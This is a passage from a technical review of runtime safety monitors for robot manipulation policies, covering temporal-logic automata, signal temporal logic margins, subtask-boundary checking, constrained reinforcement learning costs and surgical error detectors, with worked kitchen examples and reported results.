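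This is also a reset, but it happens when the unsafe state ends rather than when the subtask ends. Under R2, a monitor that returned to Clear when the gripper let go of the bowl would accept contact with a second clean bowl. *SafeManip* avoids this because its predicate for raw contact stays true after the first contact, so the automaton immediately goes back to the contaminated state. The kitchen's `raw` predicate is true only during contact, so a monitor for R2 should return to Contaminated rather than Clear.

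Raw counts of violations favour robots that do little. Huang and colleagues therefore divide them by the number of triggered events, which are the occasions when a rule begins to apply, such as the start of a grasp. If $V$ is the number of violations, $N$ the number of triggered events and $U$ the number of steps spent in violation, the main measures are

$$\frac{V}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{U}{N}$$

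If one robot releases 40 objects and 2 roll away, its violation rate is 0.05. If another releases 5 objects and 1 rolls away, its rate is 0.20, even though it has fewer violations. A rule that is never triggered adds to neither the number of violations nor the number of triggers, so a robot gets no credit for it. This matters on LIBERO, where six of the 20 rules can never apply because the scenes contain, for example, no raw food and no tap.

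The rate can exceed 1, because one event can lead to several violations. For cross-contamination it was between 1.15 and 1.96. RoboCasa, the simulated kitchen, has no way to sanitise a gripper, and many of its tasks start with raw food already touching boards and plates. Huang and colleagues reasonably attribute these figures to the tasks rather than the policies.

### Results for seven robot models

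Huang and colleagues tested seven robot models. Five ran on both RoboCasa365, with 50 kitchen tasks, and LIBERO, with 40 tabletop tasks. The other two, OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy, ran only on LIBERO. Each model made 50 attempts at every task.

On LIBERO, models with higher task success had fewer violations per triggered event ($r = -0.99$, where $-1$ is a perfect inverse relationship). On RoboCasa365, the more successful models tended to have more ($r = +0.66$). The paper reasonably concludes that greater capability does not imply greater safety. The RoboCasa365 result alone doesn't show that more capable models are more dangerous, because with only five models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

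A comparison of three training methods for one model, GR00T N1.5, is better evidence that a robot can succeed more often without becoming safer. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. Better training made the robot steadier at holding and releasing objects, but the robot also made more mistakes when transferring food and liquids.

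On RoboCasa365, 29 to 42% of rollouts broke at least one rule, depending on the model. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones, but successful rollouts still had 0.007 to 0.041. In plating and serving tasks, the rate was higher in successful rollouts (about 0.10) than overall (about 0.06), which suggests that the robots often reached the goal through unsafe contact.

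Longer tasks were also riskier. On RoboCasa365, violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 on atomic tasks, the shortest ones, to about 0.075 on long ones, and the share of rollouts with at least one violation rose from 12% to 60%. More opportunities for error can explain part of the increase in the share of rollouts, but not the increase in violations per event. Length may not be the cause of either increase, though, because long tasks also involve different work. In particular, food handling triggers the contamination rule, which has an unusually high violation rate.

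To check the monitor, Huang and colleagues ran it on recordings of people steering the robots. In the kitchen recordings, the operators broke 0.73% of the applicable rules, compared with 6.6% for the models. A person reviewed all 81 violations the monitor found in the recordings from both simulators and agreed with every one, which is good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms. The reviewer checked only 19 cases the monitor judged safe, so the audit is much weaker evidence about how many violations the monitor misses.

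All of this relies on exact simulator data. Huang and colleagues say that before using the monitor on a real robot, developers would need to measure how sensor errors affect it.

### What perception errors do to the verdict

An automaton applies its rule exactly, but the predicates it receives may be wrong. Because it stores the result of each step, one wrong predicate can affect the verdict for the rest of the run. In the kitchen example, the effect depends on which predicate is wrong. The following figures assume that errors at different steps are independent.

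- If the robot misses `raw` at half of the steps when it is touching the chicken, the verdict on R2 is still almost certainly correct. One detection is enough to move the monitor to Contaminated, and the contact lasts 501 steps.
- If it wrongly reports `clean` at 0.1% of steps, there is a 61% chance of a false alarm before the gripper reaches the bowl, because the monitor is in Contaminated for 950 steps.
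- If it wrongly reports `washed` at 0.1% of steps, there is a 36% chance that this hides the real violation. An error at any of the 450 steps from the last contact with the chicken to the bowl would clear the obligation.

The monitor could ignore any change shorter than five steps, as *SafeManip* does for some predicates. That would almost eliminate independent errors but would add a tenth of a second's delay on the kitchen robot. It wouldn't help if a rinse of the chicken looked like a wash of the gripper on camera, because that error would last for many steps.

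### Signal temporal logic

Yes-or-no predicates also hide how close a robot came to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities, such as distance or force, and gives each rule a margin of satisfaction, usually called its robustness. A positive margin means that the robot satisfies the rule and a negative one that it breaks it. The rules for calculating the margin are short:

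| Statement | Margin |
|---|---|
| The measurement is at least $c$ | The measurement minus $c$ |
| "Not" | The margin with its sign reversed |
| "And" | The smaller of the two margins |
| "Or" | The larger of the two margins |
| "Always" during a period | The smallest margin in that period |
| "Eventually" during a period | The largest margin in that period |

Suppose a designer replaces R1 with a stricter rule that the gripper must always stay at least 5 cm from the zone above the burner. At four successive measurements, the gripper is 30, 12, 4 and 9 cm away. The margins are 25, 7, −1 and 4 cm, and the margin for the whole period is the smallest of these, −1 cm. The 7 cm margin at the second measurement was an early sign that the gripper was getting close.

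The margin also shows how large a perception error would have to be to change the verdict. If every distance is accurate to within 2 cm, the final margin is too, because taking the smallest value, taking the largest or reversing a sign never increases the maximum error. A margin of −3 cm would therefore be a certain violation, but the −1 cm in the example might not be a violation, because the true margin could be as high as 1 cm.

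Margins are less useful for contact rules. A gripper touching chicken is at distance zero and can't get any closer, so contact never has a large margin and a small error can reverse the verdict. Margins are also awkward to combine when a rule limits different quantities, such as distance and force. Which margin is smaller depends on whether the designer measures distance in metres or centimetres, so the designer has to scale them first.

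### Constraints that stay active across subtasks

In Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), *STeP* is a robot system that uses STL to plan and control movements as well as to monitor them. GPT-5.4 turns the instruction for the whole task into one formula, containing constraints that must always hold and an ordered list of goals. Software then splits it into one formula for each subtask:

$$\varphi_j = \text{goal}_j \land \mathbf{G}\,\chi_1 \land \dots \land \mathbf{G}\,\chi_p$$

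Here $\chi_1,\dots,\chi_p$ are the constraints, and each subtask's formula includes all of them. The system moves to the next subtask when the margin of the current goal reaches zero. In the kitchen example, R1 would be part of all four formulas, so it would still apply after every subtask boundary.

Copying is enough for R1 because each step can be judged separately. R2 needs more. If a monitor received a fresh copy of R2 at step 1,000 and read only the steps after that, it would find no contact with raw chicken and accept the bowl, as in the reset example. The formula for the third subtask also has to include the open obligation:

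$$\text{R2} \land (\neg\texttt{clean}\;\mathbf{W}\;\texttt{washed})$$

Logicians call this rewriting "formula progression". At each step, it replaces a formula with what the rest of the run must still satisfy. The extra term contains the same information as the state Contaminated. Torshizi and colleagues model their splitting method on progression, but the form they describe copies the constraints unchanged.

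During a run, the controller plans 1.6 seconds ahead and favours movements with a larger margin. If the margin of a safety constraint falls too low, the system requests a new plan from GPT-5.4. The recorded margins can also help explain a failure. When a ketchup bottle blocked a drawer, the record showed that the drawer had stopped at the same point, still open. With up to three new plans, the robot closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the record.

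Torshizi and colleagues tested the system on 49 simulated tasks with added constraints, such as areas to avoid, a required order or a deadline. They compared it with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of their system without STL.

| System | Completed the task | Broke a constraint | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| *STeP* without STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
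| *STeP* | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The version without STL is the more informative comparison because it keeps the same high-level reasoning and style of control. But it also completed far fewer tasks, so the formulas probably helped the robot organise its work as well as obey constraints. SmolVLA was at a disadvantage because it worked from camera images, while *STeP* read object positions from the simulator.

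On a real arm, the system located objects with a depth camera and an image-labelling method, and it still completed more tasks safely than the version without STL. The camera system gave only the centre of each object, so a rule about an object's edge would also need an estimate of its size. GPT-5.4 must choose predicates from a fixed list, so the system could not express R2 if the list had no predicate for a finished wash.

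### Task safety contracts

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, divide safety conditions by when the robot must check them. A task safety contract contains three kinds of condition:

- **Invariants** must hold at every state.
- **Guards** must hold before a particular action.
- **Abort conditions** stop the robot if they become true.

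R1 would be an invariant. R3 would be a guard on opening the gripper, although it would not cover an accidental slip. R2 would be a guard on grasping the bowl, requiring a clean gripper. A picture cannot show whether the gripper is clean, so the robot's software would have to store "contaminated" as a property. R2 then becomes a rule about the property's current value instead of about past events, and the property serves the same purpose as the automaton's state.

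The main advantage of a contract is that software can check it before the robot moves. The software predicts the state after each planned action. If its model included contamination, it would find that the kitchen plan breaks the guard at the third subtask, because the plan contains no wash. An automaton that reads the trace would report the same mistake only at step 1,350, when the gripper was already touching the bowl.

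During the run, the monitor checks guards before each action and invariants after it, so it can miss a violation during an action. After any violation it detects, the robot stops and the monitor rejects all further actions. One falsely detected predicate can therefore end the task, while a missed one lets an unsafe action go ahead.

The predicates come from a hand-written library of hazard templates, and their values come from a snapshot of the scene. A language model first looks for hazards in the command. If it finds a hazard with no matching template, the system asks the user to add a template. The system creates no condition for a hazard that the language model overlooks.

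In a test with 230 written commands, the system accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems accepted 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. This test measured only whether the systems accepted a command. Obi and colleagues also tested the contracts on a real robot, but they describe the results only in general terms and give no figures for how well the guards and invariants work when perception is imperfect.

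### Temporal logic over learned embeddings

A designer can also define predicates with example images, without writing a separate detector for each one. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features, called an embedding. Similar scenes usually have similar embeddings. A predicate is true if the current image is close enough to at least one reference image:

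$$\min_{g}\, d(z_t, z_g) \le \epsilon$$

Here $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image, $z_g$ is the embedding of a reference image, $d$ is the distance between them and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. Formulas can then combine the predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until".

In one example, the reference images show an object the robot has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. At four successive steps, the distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin (the threshold minus the distance) falls from 0.082 to about −0.02, and the predicate becomes false when the robot grasps the object.

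A designer could define `raw` with images of the gripper touching chicken, but not with images of a contaminated gripper, which can look clean. Because the contact is visible only while it happens, the temporal rule has to keep track of it afterward.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on five recordings of real robots. It identified the stages of each task with an average F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B. That model is small and dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current VLMs. The method also got the order of the stages right in four of the five recordings, failing on one where different stages had similar embeddings. The reference labels came from the gripper's readings of when it was holding something, and holding is an easier predicate than `raw` or `washed`.

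The threshold determines which errors are more common. Kapoor and colleagues offer one method that balances false alarms against misses and another that limits misses:

1. Collect recordings in which the correct value of the predicate is known at every step.
2. In each recording, find the largest distance at any step where the predicate is true.
3. Sort these distances, and choose a threshold high enough to cover the required share of them. With 40 recordings and a target of 90%, it is the 37th smallest.

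If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recordings, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of detecting the predicate at every step where it is true. This lower bound covers only one predicate, so the bound for a rule that needs two might be only 80%. It also doesn't limit false alarms. In their survey of manipulation safety, Kim and colleagues distinguish this kind of statistical evidence from a formal guarantee.

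For R2, this method suits `raw` and `clean`, because missing either one can hide a violation. It would be wrong for `washed`, because a threshold that rarely misses a wash will more often report one that never happened, and the monitor would then allow a contaminated gripper to touch the bowl.

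## What does a monitor miss if it looks only at subtask boundaries?

A monitor that makes only boundary checks samples the trace. In the kitchen run, it reads five of the 2,000 states, at the start and at steps 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,999. If the gripper crosses the burner zone during steps 621 to 640 (0.4 seconds), the sampled trace satisfies R1 even though the full trace breaks it.

The monitor would usually miss a crossing this short. If a 20-step crossing were equally likely to start at any point in the run, one of the five samples would fall inside it only about 3% of the time. To be sure of catching it, the monitor would need to check every 20 steps, or about 100 times. In *SafeManip*, Huang and colleagues found that most violations were nearly instantaneous. Contamination was the main exception because it lasts until the robot cleans the gripper.

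### What sampling preserves

A sampled trace contains some of the full trace's steps in their original order. For predicates $p$ and $q$ about a single state, this determines how much we can conclude about the whole run from a verdict on the sample.

| Statement | If it is true in the sample | If it is false in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Always $p$ | Proves nothing | It is false in the full trace |
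| Eventually $p$ | It is true in the full trace | Proves nothing |
| $p$ until $q$ | Proves nothing | Proves nothing |
| Next $p$ | It is about a different step | It is about a different step |

If $p$ is false at any sampled step, the full trace violates "always $p$". But if $p$ is true at all five sampled steps, it could still be false at any of the other 1,995. For "eventually $p$", one sampled step where $p$ is true proves that the full trace satisfies it, but $p$ being false at all five doesn't prove a violation.

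A monitor that checks an "until" rule such as R2 only at subtask boundaries can both report false violations and miss real ones. Suppose the gripper touches raw chicken at step 500, and the robot washes the gripper at step 1,200 and then picks up the bowl, which R2 allows. The sample includes the contact with the chicken and the gripper holding the bowl at step 1,500, but it omits `washed`, which is true only at the step when the wash finishes. The monitor therefore reports a violation that never happened. Now suppose instead that, after touching the chicken, the gripper brushes a clean plate at step 1,100 and the robot then stops. The sample contains no contact with anything clean, so the monitor misses a real violation.

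"Next" causes a false alarm here. At step 500, the robot is placing the chicken, which is still in the gripper and not yet in the pan. At step 1,000, the next step in the sampled trace, the gripper is empty. The monitor therefore reports a release outside the pan, violating R3, although the robot let go inside the pan at step 900. R3 begins with "always", but the first row of the table doesn't apply to it because its condition involves two neighbouring steps.

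Skipping steps does no harm if they only repeat the state before them. *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020) calls two traces stutter-equivalent if they differ only in how many times each state repeats in a row. It cites a result by Peled and Wilke that the properties unaffected by such repeats are exactly those that temporal logic can express without the "next" operator. *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models* gives a matching definition for finite traces.

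In the kitchen run with the crossing, the set of true predicates changes nine times. A monitor could keep ten states, one for each stretch without a change, and still reach the right verdict on R1, R2 and R3. This works for R3 because it uses "next" only to detect a change in `held`, and the ten states include every change. The five boundary states are not enough because they omit states that occur only between boundaries, such as the one in which `hot` is true. Finding the nine changes still requires reading every step.

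### Gaps in the trace

Software developers face the same problem. Monitoring every event slows a program down, so they sometimes switch the monitor off for a while, which leaves gaps in the trace (Bartocci, 2013, *Monitoring with uncertainty*). According to *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020), a monitor that treats an incomplete trace as complete can miss violations and report false ones.

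A safer method is to represent every trace that could fit a gap, as Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) do in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, so that any definite verdict is correct. For R1, a monitor with only boundary samples would have to return "unknown" from step 500 onwards, since the gripper could have crossed the burner at any of the 499 steps the monitor did not read.

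The gripper's top speed can sometimes rule out a visit to the burner zone between two checks. If the gripper is $d_1$ from the zone at one check and $d_2$ at the next, and its top speed is $v$, a visit in between takes at least $(d_1+d_2)/v$. With both distances at 30 cm and a top speed of 50 cm a second, the checks must be less than 1.2 seconds apart to rule one out. The boundaries in the kitchen run are 10 seconds apart, so at these distances and this speed, checking only at boundaries cannot rule out a visit.

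### Summaries of a subtask's interior

A monitor can wait until subtask boundaries and still reach the right final verdict if each subtask comes with a report of how its steps changed the monitor automaton's state. For every state the automaton might be in when the subtask starts, the report gives its state at the end. These are the reports for R2 in the original kitchen run, which has no wash.

| Subtask | If the automaton starts in Clear | If it starts in Contaminated |
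|---|---|---|
| Grasp the raw chicken | Contaminated | Contaminated |
| Place the chicken in the pan | Contaminated | Contaminated |
| Grasp a clean bowl | Clear | Violated |
| Set the bowl down | Clear | Violated |

An automaton that starts in Violated stays there. If it starts in Clear, the rows take it in order to Contaminated, Contaminated, Violated and Violated, so the run breaks R2. The verdict is exact because each row combines the same 500 transitions that a step check would apply one at a time. If the robot washed the gripper at step 1,200, both entries in the third row would be Clear and the false alarm from the sampled trace would disappear.

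Looking only at subtask boundaries delays the monitor's reports but loses nothing else. R2 is breached at step 1,350, and the monitor reports it at step 1,500, three seconds later. A similar report for R1 would come at step 1,000, which is 7.6 seconds after the crossing began. These delays are short enough for a safety record but far too long for stopping the arm.

These reports reduce how much each subtask has to send, but they don't reduce the checking, because the automaton still has to run at every step. If the subtask's program receives the automaton's current state when it starts, it can send back one state instead of a whole row.

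If a monitor resets after a recovery, as those in *SafeManip* do, its automaton could be back in its initial state by the next boundary, so the report would also need to include the number of violations.

The state of the automaton at a boundary is very different from the state of the kitchen. At step 1,000, the chicken is in the pan, and the gripper is empty and away from the flame. The kitchen would be in the same state if the gripper had gone around the burner.

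The same kind of summary works for the margins of signal temporal logic. *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Li and Belta, 2016) rewards each option according to the margin over its whole path. In its example, a robot must stay inside a square region, and its margins at four successive steps are −1, 0, 1 and 1. The margin for "always" is the smallest of these, −1, from the first step, when the robot was outside the region. The end state alone would give 1. For an "always" rule, each subtask needs to report only its smallest margin, and the smallest of those is the margin for the whole run.

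By contrast, the planner in *Scalable Signal Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Space Optimization* (He, Liu and Ji, 2024) predicts one abstract state after each skill and scores plans from those states. The simulated wheeled robot combines ten skills of 100 steps each. One type of task requires it to visit some coloured regions and avoid others. A plan could score well even if its path ran through a forbidden region, as long as no skill ended there.

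He and colleagues tested 100 random rules for each of three types of task. For every type, at least 75% of plans had a positive margin in the abstract model. In the simulator, the margins were noticeably lower for tasks that required visiting regions in a fixed order. They attribute this to tight time limits and weak skills, but the test doesn't show whether the skipped steps also contributed.

### Average cost and worst-step cost

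Many methods for training safe robots use a numerical cost instead of a yes-or-no rule. The usual model, a constrained Markov decision process, tells the robot to maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le B$$

Suppose each step in the burner zone has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. The crossing then has a total cost of 20, an average of 1% over the 2,000 steps. A 2% limit on the average allows a total cost of 40, enough for two such crossings. If the limit is instead zero on the maximum cost of any step, $\max_t c_t \le 0$, the first step above the flame violates it. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites rules that forbid a robot from ever entering an unsafe region as a reason to limit the maximum.

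An expected total also averages over runs. A robot that kept its gripper above the flame for four seconds in one run out of ten, and avoided the flame in the other nine, would again average 20 steps above it per run. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the best policy under such a constraint can break the rule in individual runs.

There are several ways to make the limit stricter. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up only the excess at each step:

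$$\sum_t \max(c_t - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the cost allowed at any one step. A step that costs less than $\tau$ contributes zero rather than a negative amount, so it can't offset a step that costs more. With $\tau = 0$, the crossing has an excess of 20, and only a run with no excess satisfies R1.

*MDPO* (2026), a training method for robot hands, expresses the highest cost in a run as a sum. At each step it adds only the amount by which the cost exceeds the highest cost so far. In the crossing, that amount is 1 at step 621 and zero at every other step, so the total is 1, the same as the maximum. Training methods designed for total costs can then limit the worst step. But *MDPO* limits only the expected maximum. When every cost is 0 or 1, this is the probability that a run contains a violation, so a limit of 0.02 would let the robot cross the flame in up to 2% of runs, no matter how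 long each crossing lasted.

A budget can also be used to limit each action while the robot works. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets such a limit from the remaining budget, the remaining time and other information about the situation. If the limit were simply the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, it would start at 0.02 in the kitchen run and block any step into the burner zone. But if the robot had used none of its budget by step 1,960, it would still have 40 for the last 40 steps, so the limit would rise to 1 and the gripper could enter the zone. A rule like R1 needs a limit that unused budget cannot loosen.

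### Costs in hierarchical reinforcement learning

A high-level policy that chooses whole subtasks needs some account of the costs inside them. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built an early system of this type, called CoSHRL, for navigation:

1. A low-level policy learns to move between nearby points. It does not try to limit costs, but the system learns the probability of each possible cost for each short journey.
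2. A high-level search joins these journeys into a route. For every extension of the route, it combines the probabilities to find how likely each total cost is.
3. The search rejects the extension if the average cost in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%, is above a limit $K$.

Suppose a route has two independent journeys, and each has a 10% chance of spending five steps in a hazard and a 90% chance of spending none. The total is zero steps with probability 81%, five with probability 18% and ten with probability 1%. The mean is one step, but the average over the worst 10% of cases is 5.5. With $K = 4$, the search would accept the route if it used the mean, but reject it if it used the worst-case average.

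In a simulated maze where each step in a hazard cost 1, Lu and colleagues limited the total cost of a run to 4, 7 or 10. The robot nearly always reached its goal, but it exceeded the limit in 4 to 6% of runs. These limits deliberately allow several steps in a hazard. In a second maze, they also tried a limit of zero, which a single hazardous step would break, just as it would break a rule on the worst step. The robot exceeded that limit in 2% of runs. The high-level search relies on estimates made beforehand, and nothing in the system stops the robot partway through a journey that is going worse than expected.

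*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) builds safety into both the high-level and the low-level policy. The high-level policy sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps. A cost model estimates whether the subgoal itself is safe, and a second network estimates the total future cost of choosing it. The second network learns from the costs of all the steps between one subgoal and the next, so a dangerous path between two safe subgoals raises the estimated cost. While the low-level policy is training, a learned world model predicts the robot's state at a random moment on its way to the subgoal, and the policy incurs a penalty if that state looks unsafe.

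When Gorbov and colleagues removed the low-level part, costs varied more from run to run, because the robot could break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal. In the kitchen crossing example, the pan is the safe subgoal and the flame is on the way to it.

The complete system stayed within its cost limits in all three long tasks, but the limits were generous. In one task, a simulated arm had to push an object to a target while keeping it out of a hazardous area. The object spent an average of 12.8 steps in that area in runs of up to 100 steps, and the limit was 25. In a W-shaped maze, a walking robot was too close to a wall for an average of 183 steps in runs of up to 500, and the limit was 200. A robot with a similar record above a lit burner would break R1 in nearly every run, so a report that a system "satisfies the safety constraint" means little unless it also gives the limit.

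### The case for boundary checks

Checking only at boundaries has advantages, especially when the check needs a VLM. The VLM in *SurgeCount*, the sponge-counting robot, took an average of 8.85 seconds to respond. At that speed, checking all 2,000 steps of the kitchen run would take almost five hours. Four boundary checks would take about 35 seconds, and the robot could stand still during each one.

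The scene is also easier to interpret when the arm has stopped. During a movement, the arm may block the camera, and contact readings can flicker. Huang and colleagues found that a grasp could appear lost for a single step even though the object never left the gripper. They had to add an exception to their rules so the monitor would ignore an apparent drop if the grasp resumed before the object and gripper separated.

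A monitor that checks less often also has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 86% over 2,000 checks and 0.4% over four. Filtering out very short changes narrows this gap.

Finally, a monitor can check a clear condition at a boundary. In *MobiAgent* (2026), a system for robots that move around and handle objects, a VLM judges only whether the current subtask has met its visible completion condition. For picking up an object, one sufficient sign is that the named object moves with the gripper. Contact with a different object doesn't count. The VLM is also instructed not to treat one completed subtask as proof that the whole task has succeeded.

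CycleVLA checks each subtask slightly before its boundary. When the robot is about 90% of the way through, a VLM receives an image of the whole scene and one from the wrist, and predicts whether the subtask will succeed without repositioning. Ma and colleagues tell the VLM to let the robot continue unless there is strong visual evidence of failure. This default is sensible for avoiding needless retries but poor for a safety check, where missing a danger can be worse than pausing. In the kitchen, the check would happen at around step 950, more than six seconds after the gripper left the burner zone. The VLM could correctly predict success despite an earlier violation, just as the successful rollouts in *SafeManip* could contain violations.

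A monitor can give a wrong answer even when the question is clear and the scene is still. In one test, *Guardian* (2025), a VLM trained to detect robot failures, correctly identified that a robot had moved a pot to the burner on the right, but missed that the pot was above the burner rather than below it.

Boundary checks are most useful when a violation leaves evidence that lasts until the next boundary. If the robot breaks the bowl or drops the chicken on the stove, a check several seconds later can still find the damage. But a gripper that has passed through the heat above a burner, or touched raw chicken, may look the same as before, so the check may miss the violation.

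## Does a monitor work better when it knows the current subtask?

A robot should open its gripper when the chicken is in the pan, but not while carrying it there. The main argument for using subtask labels is that they let a monitor apply different limits to different subtasks. But labels can be late, wrong or missing. In the kitchen run, a label that changed 25 steps late was enough to make the monitor miss the chicken falling. Much of the evidence for using labels comes from surgical robots, and many monitors for learned policies don't use them.

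### Separate limits for each subtask

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon steers the instruments from a console, so the robot's software has no plan that names the current subtask. A monitor has to infer it from the movements. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, built such a monitor at the University of Virginia. To imitate the removal of damaged tissue, five people steered a Raven II surgical robot to pick up a block and drop it in a receptacle. The monitor worked as follows:

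1. A clustering program divided ten fault-free recordings into subtasks, such as "grabbing the block" and "moving to the receptacle".
2. For each subtask, the monitor stored the highest and lowest values of the instrument's position and the gripper's angle.
3. In a new run, it inferred the current subtask and raised an alarm if a value went outside that subtask's limits.

A single limit on the gripper's angle would not work for the whole task. The robot dropped the block if the gripper opened beyond about 0.8 radians on the way to the receptacle, but it had to open the gripper at least that far over the receptacle to release the block.

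The researchers then altered the recorded commands to cause sudden jumps and dropped blocks. They tested the exact limits and limits widened by one standard deviation.

| Fault | Limits | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Exact | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sudden jump | Widened | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dropped block | Exact | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Dropped block | Widened | 6 of 6 | 1 of 10 |

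With the exact limits, the alarm came an average of 1.7 seconds before a jump caused a failure and 14.4 seconds before the robot dropped the block. But the results for jumps depended entirely on the width of the limits. The study didn't compare these limits with a single set for the whole task, so it doesn't show how much the subtasks helped. The inferred boundaries were up to 76 video frames late on average, about 2.5 seconds, and during that time the monitor would have applied the previous subtask's limits.

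### A separate detector for each gesture

*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) makes the missing comparison between a monitor that knows the current subtask and one that doesn't. Surgical researchers use "gesture" to mean a short subtask, such as pushing the needle through the tissue. In the paper's context-aware monitor, one neural network identifies the current gesture from the instruments' movements. The monitor then uses a second network trained to detect errors in that gesture alone.

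The suturing data came from JIGSAWS, a set of recordings of surgeons practising on a bench-top model. The researchers also simulated a block-moving task and injected faults into it. The gesture classifier correctly labelled 84.5% of the suturing data and 95.2% of the block data.

| Task | Gesture information | AUC | F1 | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | Correct gestures | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.05 s early |
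| Suturing | Predicted gestures | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.06 s late |
| Suturing | None | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.22 s early |
| Moving blocks | Predicted gestures | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.69 s late |
| Moving blocks | None | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.46 s late |

Knowing the gesture improved the AUC by 0.10 to 0.12, and using predicted gestures instead of correct ones kept most of that benefit. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random erroneous example higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

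The alarms came later, partly because the monitor had to identify the gesture first, but the timing figures are uncertain, with standard deviations of about one second for suturing and five seconds for moving blocks. The suturing labels also mark a whole gesture as erroneous, no matter when in the gesture the mistake occurred, so an "early" alarm may have come during the previous gesture.

Alarm timing near gesture changes varied widely. For pushing the needle through the tissue, the average alarm was 1.8 seconds late with correct boundaries and 2.6 seconds late with predicted ones. For transferring the needle between hands, the average alarm was almost exactly on time with both.

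The classifier was sometimes much slower when the surgeon was making an error. On average, it recognised "reaching for the needle" 0.15 seconds early, but 2.3 seconds late when the gesture contained an error. For "orienting the needle", the delay grew from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds. A classifier's labels can therefore be less accurate during errors, when the monitor depends on them most, than its overall accuracy suggests.

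Each separate detector also has less training data. Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh addressed this in *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2022) by combining examples of the same gesture from two tasks, suturing and passing a needle through rings. Their best network, which compares a new movement with stored normal ones, had an F1 of 0.33 for "positioning the needle" when trained on suturing alone (22 erroneous examples) and 0.87 when trained on both tasks (77).

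The paper reports an average F1 of 0.95 for this approach, but the five gestures it lists score between 0.87 and 0.95, so the true average is probably about 0.91. That would still be better than the 0.87 and 0.81 for detectors that covered every gesture in one task. All of these figures apply only when the monitor already knows the gesture. Li and colleagues warn that in real use a misclassified gesture would start the wrong detector.

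### Written descriptions instead of a selected label

A monitor can use information about gestures without first choosing one. In *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026) gave a network written descriptions of possible gestures and errors, in patterns such as "a surgeon is [gesture] but [error]". A text model turns each description into a list of numbers. The network then compares the descriptions with two seconds of video and estimates the probability of an error. It receives all the descriptions at once, so it cannot pick the wrong gesture and then run the wrong detector.

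The researchers tested the method on JIGSAWS and on SAR-RARP50, which contains videos of real operations. The table gives F1 scores.

| Information given to the network | JIGSAWS | SAR-RARP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.719 | 0.590 |
| Video and features learned from gesture labels | 0.695 | 0.709 |
| Video and descriptions of gestures | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| Video and descriptions of gestures with errors | 0.745 | 0.712 |
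| Video and descriptions of contacts with errors | 0.730 | 0.746 |
| Video, gestures with errors, and instrument movements | 0.760 | not available |

On JIGSAWS, naming the gestures did not help by itself. The gain came from describing what could go wrong and adding the instruments' movements, and it was small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.05 across test splits. The top scores are higher than those of the best earlier methods by a relative 5% on JIGSAWS and 16.6% on SAR-RARP50.

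The SAR-RARP50 gain is larger but starts from a very low baseline. About 40% of the two-second windows contain an error, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.57, almost as good as the video-only network's. The best system classified 62.3% of windows correctly, compared with about 60% for a monitor that never raised an alarm. The descriptions added useful information, but this monitor is still far too unreliable to protect a patient.

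### Monitors that use no subtask labels

A flat policy has no subtask labels, and a general-purpose robot may get tasks for which nobody has prepared any. Many monitors for learned policies therefore check the policy itself for signs of trouble.

One sign of failure is a plan that keeps changing. Suppose the kitchen robot predicts 50 actions and executes the first 25. Its next chunk also covers the remaining 25 steps, and in normal operation the two predictions for those steps should be similar. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel that checks for this similarity. Sentinel samples many possible chunks at each call to the policy, measures how far their distribution has moved since the last call, and adds up these distances over the run. It raises an alarm if the total crosses a threshold.

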